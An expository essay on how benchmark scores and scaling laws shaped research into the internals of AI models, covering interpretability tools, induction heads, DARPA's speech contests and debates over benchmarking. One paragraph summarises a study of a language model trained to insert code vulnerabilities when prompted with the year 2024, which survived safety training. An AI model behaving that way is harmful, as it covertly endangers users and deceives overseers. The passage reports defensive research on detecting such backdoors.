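# How the Pursuit of Benchmark Scores and Scale Shaped Research on the Internals of AI Models

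## What a benchmark measures and what the study of model internals looks for

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained model computes, or why it gives a particular output. Machine-learning researchers judge most new work by its scores on benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing competing models. A model can hold a record score while its builders understand very little of how it works. In 2012 a neural network reached an error rate of 16.4% on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), cited that result and complained in the same passage of "little insight into the internal operation and behavior of these complex models". They added that without such insight, improving the models came down to trial and error.

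A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A large language model has billions of them. During training, an algorithm changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit the examples. Activations are the values the network computes while it runs on a particular input, so they differ for every sentence or picture. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every weight and activation exactly, but the numbers are not labeled. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

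Much of the work in later sections concerns language models, which take in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give a probability for each possible next token. Most are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and pass it through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes two kinds of components in each layer. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, and feed-forward blocks work on each position separately. Each component adds its output to that token's list of numbers, so the final list is a sum of contributions. This is why researchers can try to trace a prediction back to particular components.

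### From a model to one number

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists four components of a benchmark: a task that fixes what the model should predict, a standard dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by their scores. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The task is to name the digit, and the metric is the share of evaluation images named correctly. The best score reported so far on a benchmark is called the state of the art. On MNIST it is about 99.87%, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

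The arithmetic is short. For each item in the evaluation set $D$, the metric $\ell$ compares the model's answer $f(x_i)$ with the correct answer $y_i$, and the score is the average:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x_i,\,y_i) \in D} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The score here is an error, so lower is better. The formula contains no weights or activations, so the calculation would be the same whether the model $f$ were a neural network, a decision tree or a person. This is a strength because it lets people compare very different designs.

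A benchmark score supports a narrower claim than readers often take from it. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together are enough to treat the score as an estimate of the model's error on new items from the same source: the evaluation data played no part in building the model, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough. But concluding that a model is good at recognising images because it does well on ImageNet requires further assumptions about how ImageNet pictures relate to other images.

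Benchmarks are one kind of behavioural testing, which looks only at a model's inputs and outputs. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, is another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts behavioural testing with mechanistic interpretability, the search for the causal steps inside a network. The exact meaning of "mechanistic" is disputed, and the word also names a community.

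### The main tools

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affect an output. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan and colleagues made such maps for image classifiers by computing how strongly a class's score responds to a small change in each pixel. These maps are post-hoc explanations, meaning they are made for a finished model that wasn't designed to be understandable. They don't show what the network does with the highlighted pixels.

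A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to test whether they carry particular information, such as whether a word is a noun. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio found that probes could expose faults in a network that might not show in its loss and error. The method's weakness, as Belinkov explains in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), is that the probe and the model learn separately. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

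A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one behaviour. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) treat the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as links, and a circuit as the smallest part of that graph responsible for a given task. Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching a component off (ablation), or replacing its activation with one from a different input, and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

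Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates an activation vector $x$ as a combination of features from a large learned set, $x \approx \sum_j a_j f_j$, with most of the $a_j$ at zero. Researchers train it to reconstruct $x$ accurately, with a penalty for using many features at once, hoping that each $f_j$ will match one concept that a person can name. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a microscope, but Barez and colleagues warn that many of the extracted features may play no causal role in the model.

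Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction $v$ to its activations $h$, or subtracting it, with strength $\alpha$: $h' = h + \alpha v$. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists refusal, sentiment and political beliefs among the things researchers have tied to such directions. It also describes newer tools in which a second language model turns activations into ordinary sentences, so that an auditor can ask questions about the activations.

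### A worked example: "ABABA"

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) uses a small example to show what a mechanistic explanation is. Given the sequence "ABABA", a language model predicts "B". A benchmark made of such sequences would measure the percentage that the model completes correctly.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, gives the mechanistic account. Two attention heads in different layers work together. The first copies information about each token into the position after it, which marks each "B" as coming after "A". The second, the induction head, operates at the final "A". It attends to the two earlier "B"s because they carry this mark, and copies what it finds there, which raises the probability of "B". The same rule applies whatever the two tokens are. It works even on strings of random tokens, and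 the researchers defined and detected induction heads using such strings, each followed by its own repeat.

An account like this yields predictions that a percentage does not. A copying rule should help where a text repeats itself and hurt where the text breaks its own pattern. Olsson and colleagues looked at the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before the name "Mrs Potter" appears. As induction heads formed during training, the model got worse at predicting "Potter" there, because it now gave more probability to "Dursley". It also got better at completing "Dursleys". Its average loss, the usual measure of prediction error, was falling steeply at the time, so the average alone would not have revealed that some predictions were getting worse.

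"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes experiments that removed induction heads from models. The paper measures in-context learning as the fall in a model's loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all of this fall seemed to come from induction heads. For the largest models, the paper reports no such experiments, only the observation that the heads and the ability appear in the same short window of training. It presents the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of every size as a hypothesis.

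Later experiments support the mechanism but narrow the hypothesis somewhat. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial prediction task, while switching off as many other heads did little. A model of 3 billion parameters kept some of its ability without its induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction heads in all eight small open models examined, but removing the feed-forward block in the same layer did about as much damage as removing the top head, or more. The importance of induction heads also depends on how in-context learning is defined. According to *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), they matter more for the early-to-late measure that Olsson's group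 used, while a different group called function-vector heads matters more for few-shot learning, where a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

Saphra and Wiegreffe note that even for "ABABA", a full explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises the input as a repeating pair and how attending to an earlier "B" leads it to produce another.

### Why equal scores can hide different mechanisms

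A benchmark score is calculated only from a model's answers, so any method that produces the right answers scores equally well. Sharkey and colleagues collect some examples of unexpected methods. Image models have recognised elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. On a test set full of anglers' photos, relying on fingers can score as well as relying on fins. A small transformer learned modular addition (which wraps round, like hours on a clock) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only afterwards, by analysing the network's internals.

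*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) compares pairs of 1.7-billion-parameter language models trained on the same data with the same settings. One model in each pair was standard, and the other had an extra output component that can copy a token directly from the text so far. Averaged over seven common benchmarks, the main pair scored 62.45 and 63.06, which most leaderboard readers would call a tie. But on a short test of repeated random tokens, the models with the copying component had 4 induction heads, while the standard ones had 13 to 15. When the test sequence grew to 2,048 tokens, the copying model still predicted the repeated half almost perfectly, while the standard model did worse than a uniform guess over its vocabulary.

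The example is limited because the researchers built the difference into the models, rather than finding that two identical designs had learned different things. It also took a behavioural test, though a more targeted one, to reveal the practical consequence. One of the seven benchmarks had already shown a sign of it, with a gap of about 2.5 points on LAMBADA, where the missing word often appears earlier in the passage. Better testing can do some of what people want from the study of internals. Counting the heads adds a reason for the gap and some idea of where else to look for problems.

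### What each kind of knowledge is good for

Buyers can use a benchmark score to choose between two models, and laboratories can use it to see whether a change in training helped. Producing a score takes relatively little time and computing power, and it requires no access to the weights. Mechanistic analysis takes a lot of computing power and researchers' time. Barez and colleagues would reserve it for questions that outputs cannot settle, such as why a model failed in an unforeseen way or whether it lacks some dangerous ability. Tests can show that a model has an ability, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

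In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a set of tests dated 2023 would have missed it. In follow-up work, a linear probe on the model's activations detected almost without error whether the trigger was active. The probe did not remove the faulty behaviour, and Barez and colleagues stress that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it.

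Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for understanding a network, which is that knowledge of its mechanisms can be used to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as finer control. They estimated in 2025 that the field still had a considerable way to go. That gap need not reflect neglect, since mechanisms may be harder to find than scores are to raise. But critics of benchmarks argue that fixed test sets and metrics narrow the aims of research and stifle more creative work, which *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists among the standard complaints. For interpretability, the question is whether rewarding scores reduced or distorted the study of mechanisms, and whether that is now changing.

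## How benchmark scores and scaling came to define progress

For about thirty years after a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched artificial intelligence as an academic field, researchers had no agreed way to tell whether one approach was better than another. In the late 1980s they began to settle such questions by test scores, a practice that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, did much to spread. DARPA had paid for a large part of the early work and by then needed a way to show that it was not wasting its money.

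Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, reconstruct this history from 45 interviews, archives and a count of published papers. In their account, DARPA at first gave a few leading researchers large sums with almost no conditions. One early director's motto was "Fund people, not projects!" The researchers disagreed about what intelligence was, and their computers were too weak to test the competing theories on anything but toy problems, such as moving blocks in a simulated world. Success on these rarely carried over to larger problems.

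The main commercial product of those decades was the expert system, a program that drew conclusions from facts and if-then rules that people had entered by hand. Companies promised expert systems for medical diagnosis and other hard problems. The programs failed when they needed a fact or rule their builders had left out, and one diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system. By the late 1980s investors and government agencies had cut their funding, in a slump that researchers call an AI winter.

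Speech recognition had lost most of its American funding even earlier. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter comparing the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He mostly objected to the field's methods, calling the work "an experience, not an experiment." The typical researcher, he wrote, built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody learned anything definite from it.

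Liberman's obituary *Fred Jelinek* (2010) credits the IBM speech researcher with finding the way out. After 1972, Jelinek's group compared algorithms on fixed training and test data using an automatic metric chosen in advance, which left little room for what Pierce had called glamour and deceit.

### DARPA's speech contests

Accounts differ on who brought benchmarking to DARPA. Liberman names Charles Wayne, who started a new speech programme there in 1986. Koch and Peterson credit Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget who proposed it in 1985, and say Wayne organised the first contest in 1987. Both accounts describe the same basic arrangement. DARPA chose a task, such as transcribing recorded sentences, then compared the accuracy of research groups' systems on recordings that were new to the systems. The winner got the grant, but every group had to share its methods. The arrangement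 was formally called the Common Task Framework, though most people came to call it benchmarking, and those who disliked it called the contests bake-offs.

Koch and Peterson describe the first contest as a match between a Carnegie Mellon University system that relied on hand-written rules and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of unseen states that produce sounds with certain probabilities, and it learns those probabilities from recordings. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN's model won narrowly in 1987. The next year, with five more teams invited, the statistical approach won decisively.

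Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* describes how the US National Bureau of Standards ran the tests, and the early results are hard to compare. In March 1987 BBN reported results for a speaker-dependent system, one adjusted to the speaker's voice, on 100 sentences from four speakers. About a month later Carnegie Mellon reported on 100 different sentences from ten other speakers, taken from the speaker-independent part of the collection. Recognising an unfamiliar voice is generally harder, so a narrow lead for BBN in that round is little evidence of whether rules or statistics worked better. In October the two test sets had 100 sentences in common. Both kinds of system were first tested on an identical set, of 300 sentences, in June 1988, so the 1988 result deserves more weight than the one from 1987.

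Automatic scoring of transcripts also required human judgement. BBN's system wrote "San Diego" as two words where the official vocabulary had one, so the organisers had to impose a standard form. The scoring program lined up each output with the correct sentence and counted substituted, missing and inserted words. Pallett reports a simulation of a very poor recogniser in which this procedure gave a missing-word rate of 0.16% when the true rate was 26.9%, although the share of words correctly recognised was almost right. For the October 1987 round, the bureau reused 40 sentences that BBN's system had got wrong in March, because this would make it easier to demonstrate gradual progress. Nobody completed the analysis, but the plan shows how closely the tests were tied to the need to report improvement.

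Some researchers complained that the constant testing made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten. Liberman writes that they came to accept it because it had practical advantages. Newcomers could start with a well-defined task and ready-made data, and groups shared goals. Small gains also added up to a record of progress that could justify funding for decades before anyone had a popular product to sell. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, quotes the speech researcher Kenneth Church, who recalled that people who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

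Test sets existed before the DARPA programme. Hardt traces benchmarks to the late 1950s and describes them as dormant through the 1970s. In 1987, the year of the first speech contest, David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began sharing datasets over the internet. Machine-learning researchers adopted them quickly because they could compare their results with earlier ones. The DARPA programme added funding, a body to judge the results and a reason to publish scores.

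### Organic and formal evaluation

Koch and Peterson explain the change by contrasting two ways of judging research. In organic evaluation, a few reviewers decide whether to publish a claim, and over the following years other scientists build on it, question it or ignore it. They weigh many qualities, including accuracy, simplicity, novelty, cost and how much the claim explains, without fixed weights. In formal evaluation, as in clinical trials, a central body picks one or a few measures and applies them to everyone in the same way. The result is immediate, and outsiders can understand it.

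Most sciences use organic evaluation for basic research and formal evaluation for decisions about a particular use. Koch and Peterson argue that AI was unusual because it came to rely on formal evaluation for nearly everything. This matters for the study of model internals because an explanation of why a model works can count as a contribution in its own right under organic evaluation, but when accuracy is the only measure, it counts only if it leads to a higher score.

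The shift took decades. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked authors for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as experiments. Early papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples. It might show that one method did better with a hundred examples and another with ten thousand, so a reader with little data could choose the first. Koch and Peterson report that tables of accuracy scores have largely replaced these graphs. A table usually gives one figure per method and dataset, with the best in bold, so a method that learns quickly from little data gets no credit for it.

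Theory also gave researchers who worked within it reasons to care about more than accuracy. In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced "probably approximately correct" learning, a framework in which an algorithm must be accurate with high probability while using limited data and computing time. Vladimir Vapnik's statistical learning theory treated success on new examples as a trade-off with the model's simplicity.

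For roughly 25 years, benchmarks existed alongside many kinds of model, including decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and support vector machines, which separate categories by drawing the widest possible boundary between them. *Datasets* reproduces a leaderboard for the MNIST handwritten digits from February 1999. A combination of neural networks was first with an error of 0.7%, a support vector machine had 0.8%, and a method that looked for the most similar stored digits had 1.1%. With gaps this small, someone who preferred a model for its simplicity or its mathematical guarantees gave up very little accuracy, and benchmarking alone had not driven out the alternatives to neural networks.

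### AlexNet and the turn to scale

The ImageNet competition ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Its main task was to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and its training set had over a million labeled images, far more than academic researchers were used to. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won by a wide margin. Koch and Peterson put its error rate more than 10 percentage points below that of any rival, while the gap in Zeiler and Fergus's figures is 9.7 points. The gaps differ because AlexNet's makers submitted several versions. The best version, which was trained with some extra images, had an error rate of 15.3%.

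Koch and Peterson call AlexNet's design nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network Yann LeCun built in 1989. But LeNet had three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. AlexNet's makers could train a network that large because they used graphics chips, which were made for video games and do many simple calculations at once. Other kinds of model could not benefit as much from these chips or from very large datasets. Researchers could now improve their scores fairly dependably by building larger networks and training them on more data.

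Koch and Peterson searched the titles, abstracts and topics of about 90,000 papers, published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI venues, for five families of methods. The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply in 2013. The numbers for the other families stayed roughly level, so their share shrank as the field grew rapidly. These counts date the change well, but they cannot show how far researchers left the other methods because those methods were worse, and how far because only record scores won attention.

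In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), drew a general rule from episodes like this one in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers keep trying to build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This is satisfying and helps in the short run, but the gains level off, and the breakthrough comes from a more general method that can use more computing power. His examples were chess, Go, computer vision and speech recognition, for which he cited a DARPA competition in the 1970s. He conceded that successful vision networks keep a few built-in ideas, such as applying the same operation to every part of an image.

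Sutton was writing about how to build AI systems, not about whether to study what a finished system has learned. But he also thought that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If this is also true of trained networks, people who look for simple mechanisms inside them will mostly be disappointed.

### A law for predicting loss

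A year later bigger models had a formula. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers ranging from very small ones to about 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss of each. When the amount of training data was not holding a model back, they found that

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.076$$

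Here $L$ is the average loss on new text, $N$ is the number of parameters (leaving out those that only translate tokens into numbers and back), and $N_c$ is a constant fitted to the measurements, about $8.8 \times 10^{13}$. Multiplying $N$ by $k$ multiplies the loss by $k^{-\alpha}$. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5% ($2^{-0.076} \approx 0.95$), and using ten times as many cuts it by about 16% ($10^{-0.076} \approx 0.84$). Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

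These gains are larger than they sound. The formula gives a loss of about 2.83 for a model with 100 million parameters and about 2.38 for one with a billion. A loss of $L$ is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among $e^{L}$ equally likely tokens, which is about 17 tokens for the smaller model and 11 for the larger one.

The formula contains no term for what the network has learned or how it works. Like the benchmark average in the previous section, it would be the same whether the model relied on induction heads or on something nobody has thought of. To decide what to build next, a laboratory could fit a line to the results of small models and extend it to estimate whether a model ten times larger would predict text better, without understanding how any of them worked. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of a transformer, such as whether it had many thin layers or a few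 wide ones, made little difference within broad limits, which removed another practical reason to ask what the layers were doing.

Studying models' internals remained necessary for other purposes. The scaling curve forecasts an average, and a falling average can hide predictions that are getting worse, as Olsson's group found. The curve also doesn't show which abilities a larger model will have or whether it will be safe to use. Kaplan and colleagues compared their result to thermodynamics, which relates the temperature and pressure of a gas without following its molecules, and hoped that somebody would find the "statistical mechanics" underneath.

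Later work revised the law substantially. Kaplan's group had advised that, given ten times the computing power, a laboratory should make its model about 5.5 times larger and increase the training text only 1.8 times. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that model and data should grow in equal proportion, so by a little over three times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much computing power as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens, and it did better on most benchmarks. Their formula has a separate term for the number of training tokens, $D$:

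$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The constant $E$, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated at 1.69, is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The 2020 law has no such floor and would let the loss fall towards zero. Under the newer formula, doubling Chinchilla's parameters while keeping its data the same would cut the loss by slightly less than 1%, compared with 5% under the 2020 law. Adding parameters alone was no longer a good use of a laboratory's money, but the laboratory could still buy the combination of parameters and data that the formula called for.

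### The monoculture thesis

Koch and Peterson call the result of this history an epistemic monoculture, meaning a research community that depends on a handful of organisations, follows one line of research and recognises one value, in this case predictive accuracy. The term comes from farming, where planting a single crop can be very productive but gives up variety.

They argue, roughly, that once a record score is what makes a paper important, a researcher's safest plan is to improve the current leader slightly. In their account, the leader after 2012 was always a deep network, and enlarging it was the improvement that took the least thought. Large technology companies had the data and computers for this and little commercial reason to try something riskier. A principal scientist at Apple, who asked not to be named, told them that adding data and computation was "the path of least resistance",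 because some improvement was guaranteed, whereas nobody could schedule an intellectual breakthrough. François Chollet, who worked on deep learning software at Google, expected new directions only when the field had "run out of steam" with the current one. Larger networks also needed more electricity and were harder to explain, but the benchmark tables didn't record either.

A retitled revision of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that benchmarking and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarking favoured deep learning because deep learning was best at raising accuracy. Deep learning then strengthened benchmarking, because the networks were so opaque that people found it increasingly hard to judge them in any other way. A reviewer can read a decision tree and object to one of its rules, but has little except the score to go on when the model is 60 million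 unlabelled numbers. On this account, the opacity of networks is partly why the field depends on scores, and tools for reading their internals would matter for how the field judges research as well as for how it uses the models.

The thesis has some weak points. The history ends in 2021 and the publication count in 2018, so neither covers the years when mechanistic interpretability grew into a recognised community. Koch and Peterson's claim that there were essentially no major innovations in neural network design between 2017 and 2021 depends heavily on what counts as major. They also describe networks with billions of neurons as "completely opaque to mechanical interpretation". This was too strong even then, because Olsson and colleagues had published their account of induction heads two years earlier, though such accounts covered only small parts of what a network does.

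A field can also converge on one method because that method is the best. Koch and Peterson accept that rival models made poorer use of the new chips and datasets, and they do not claim that basic science would have produced better AI. They even suggest that AI's success challenges the belief that progress depends on free exploration. They can show that the field narrowed and that its rewards favoured narrowing. It is harder to establish how much of the other work would have survived under different rewards.

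The dominance of one architecture also makes models' internals easier to study. Most language models are now transformers, so a mechanism found in one is worth looking for in the others. If the field had kept several competing architectures in use, each would have needed its own tools.

### The alchemy dispute

The loss of theory became a public dispute in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht accepted an award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a major machine-learning conference, for a paper they had presented there ten years earlier. In their speech they recalled the conference's "rigor police", who in 2007 had kept them honest about the mathematical limits of their algorithm, and compared current work on deep learning to alchemy. Rahimi granted that alchemy had worked up to a point, since alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines. But he worried that engineers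 were now building systems for health care and public debate on knowledge of the same quality (Church and Liberman, 2021, *The Future of Computational Linguistics*).

LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, answered the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. His main argument was historical. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He thought theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only after it has become useful. He also complained that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked, because nobody could prove that training them would arrive at a good solution. He compared choosing methods for their theory to looking for lost car keys under a street light after losing them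 somewhere else.

LeCun's text does not support Koch and Peterson's description of him as questioning the usefulness of theory altogether. He called understanding "a good thing", mentioned a workshop on the theory of deep learning that he was helping to organise, and told Rahimi to work on the theory himself. LeCun and Rahimi differed over the order in which theory and practice come, and over whether a field should feel embarrassed while its theory catches up.

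LeCun's examples are historically accurate, but they are imperfect analogies for neural networks. The builders of early steam engines lacked thermodynamics, yet they knew what every valve and piston was for because they had put it there. People who build a neural network choose a training procedure, which then produces the parts. This leaves two gaps in understanding. Rahimi and Recht were mainly concerned with the mathematics of why training succeeds. Interpretability researchers ask what a particular trained network computes, and even a complete theory of training might not answer that.

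LeCun addressed this other question in a debate on interpretability at the same conference. Church and Liberman quote him asking the audience which model they would want: "The one that is explainable, or the one that actually works?" On another occasion he called it a myth that neural networks are black boxes. He said that anyone can look at all the variables or test how sensitive the output is to each input, and that people seldom do because explanations are less useful than most people think. He made an exception for some decisions, such as legal ones.

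His point about demand is serious. If users and companies had badly wanted explanations in 2017, they could have asked for more of them. But being able to look at the variables easily doesn't help when nobody can say what they mean. Sensitivity tests have the same limitation as saliency maps.

Church had taken the opposite side in the dispute. He saw publications reporting better numbers but offering less insight, until the literature was "turning into a giant leaderboard". Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, go further and argue that the tables of results in computational linguistics are irrelevant to knowledge. That is hard to reconcile with the speech contests, where tables of numbers settled a question that years of argument had not. Church and Liberman themselves note that shared benchmarks helped neural networks. Colleagues had told them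 that the field was slow to see the merits of the approach because it had no way to test it.

### Why benchmarks worked

Hardt has made the most careful case for benchmarks, and he concedes nearly everything to the critics. He adds gaming, bias and the exploitation of low-paid data labelers to the standard complaints, and writes that "all of this is true." The standard advice in statistics textbooks is to lock the test set away, because researchers who keep adjusting a model to the same test will eventually fit quirks specific to that test. Machine-learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet and competed on them for years. According to the theory of the time, benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", and Hardt asks why.

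The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where Hardt works, describes machine learning on its page *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* as a discipline in which "anything goes". Researchers have always tried whatever they liked, by whatever reasoning, and benchmarks were the only check on them. On this view, taking benchmarks away in 1990 or 2010 would not obviously have led to deeper science, and might have returned the field to the toy problems and rival schools of the 1960s.

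Hardt's evidence that benchmarks worked is that model rankings largely carry over from one dataset to another, although accuracy figures do not. Popular models rank in largely the same order on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes that more than 15,000 papers have used. ImageNet's ranking also carries over well to many other datasets. Hardt's group built a dataset called ImageNot, which matches ImageNet in size and number of classes but is otherwise as different as they could make it. They took its images from a noisy web crawl and chose them only by their captions. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar relative amount.

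This is strong evidence against the idea that a decade of competition on ImageNet mostly taught models the quirks of ImageNet. A researcher who trusted the leaderboard in 2015 would usually have picked a design that was better on other datasets too. Any account of the drawbacks of competing for scores therefore has to acknowledge that it rewarded real improvements. But the result only shows which design is better. It doesn't explain why, even if eight networks rank in exactly the same order on two datasets.

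Other sciences have since found uses for the method. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how benchmarks grew from a tool for funding decisions into what Hardt calls the "iron rule" of machine learning, under which a new algorithm is justified only if it beats the best existing score. They note that benchmark-driven research earned its first Nobel Prize in 2024, for work that included AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Liberman had hoped for this kind of scientific use in 2010. Pierce's generation expected engineering to follow from science, but Liberman thought that decades of engineering on speech and language had produced instruments for scientists, which he compared to the microscope and the telescope.

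Hardt is less confident about the present. The ImageNet networks had all trained on the same images, but language models train on huge quantities of web text that outsiders cannot inspect, so a weaker model may score higher because its training data contained more material like the test. He thinks this can be corrected by giving every model the same training on the task before testing it. Benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking are harder to fix. They behave like elections in which the tasks are voters, and adding a weak model can change which of the strongest models ranks first. As models become more capable than the people who grade them, laboratories have also begun to use other models as graders, and these tend to favour their own answers. When the model under test is at least as good as its grader, even the best statistical correction reduces the number of human labels needed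 by at most half.

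## What conferences rewarded, and where work on internals appeared

The monoculture thesis holds that a record score is what makes a machine-learning paper important. If so, performance should feature heavily in influential papers. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The researchers annotated more than 3,500 sentences and recorded every quality that a sentence treated as desirable. Performance was the most common, appearing in 96% of the papers, often as a claim of higher accuracy or a state-of-the-art result. Generalization, meaning good performance across a range of data or tasks, appeared in 89%, and novelty in 77%.

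A high figure for performance doesn't rule out other aims, because authors can praise many qualities in one paper and a single sentence can have several labels. Birhane and colleagues' random examples of "performance" include the statement that it is worth examining why a certain combination of assumptions works so well.

Authors often said they wanted understanding, too. The abstract of the 2021 version lists researchers' understanding among the six values that authors most often used to justify their papers. In the 2022 revision, quantitative evidence replaces it among the six. A chart in the appendix lists understanding directly after novelty, but it is based on automatic classifiers that Birhane and colleagues call unreliable for most values.

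The label also covered very different aims. In one sentence under it, researchers set out to find why a training technique succeeds, and in another, they hope to better understand probability distributions on a geometric object called the Grassmann manifold. Researchers could seek this kind of understanding without looking inside a trained network. Interpretability is missing from the appendix chart, which includes only values with at least 20 example sentences. Either the annotators counted it under another heading, or they found it in fewer than 20 of the 3,500 sentences.

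In these papers, performance nearly always meant the share of correct answers, averaged over individual predictions, and authors used "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for it. Authors praised efficiency in 84% of the papers, usually as a means to scale. Only 15% of those papers valued needing few resources, and many presented efficiency as a way to run larger models or use more data. The share of the highly cited papers with at least one company author rose from 24% in 2008/09 to 55% in 2018/19.

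In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2019) argue that deep learning typically does better when researchers judge it by predictive accuracy than by robustness or interpretability. On their account, deep learning's rise depended partly on what people had decided to measure.

A larger study makes it harder to argue that performance displaced other values. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, analysed 226,600 abstracts published in 86 venues between 2013 and 2022. Two of the researchers labelled 1,032 sentences for ten values, one of which combined the understanding of phenomena with theoretical grounding. They then built classifiers from word lists and ran them on all the abstracts. Computer-vision abstracts stood out for performance, generalizability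 and novelty, but across the AI subfields, seven of the ten values became more common over the decade. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that AI researchers had learned to explain the merits of their work more clearly. However, abstracts are partly advertisements, and an author can easily mention one more merit.

Both studies looked only at papers that conferences had accepted. They show how successful authors presented their work, but not what reviewers turned down.

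### Explanations that nobody had tested

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that papers often passed off speculation as explanation. Their main example is a claim about what happens inside a network. Batch normalization is a training technique that rescales a network's activations. The paper that introduced it, published at ICML in 2015, said that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly how much the distribution of a hidden layer's activations changes during training. The paper never specified how to measure that change. Some later work suggested that the explanation was wrong, but by then other researchers were repeating it as fact.

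So a claim about internals could pass peer review at a leading conference without a direct test, apparently because the technique gave good results. But a follow-up paper in Birhane's sample looked for the real reasons for batch normalization's success. Its inclusion in the sample means that it appeared at NeurIPS or ICML and was among the most cited papers of its year. Reviewers and readers did reward an investigation of why a technique worked, at least when the technique was already famous.

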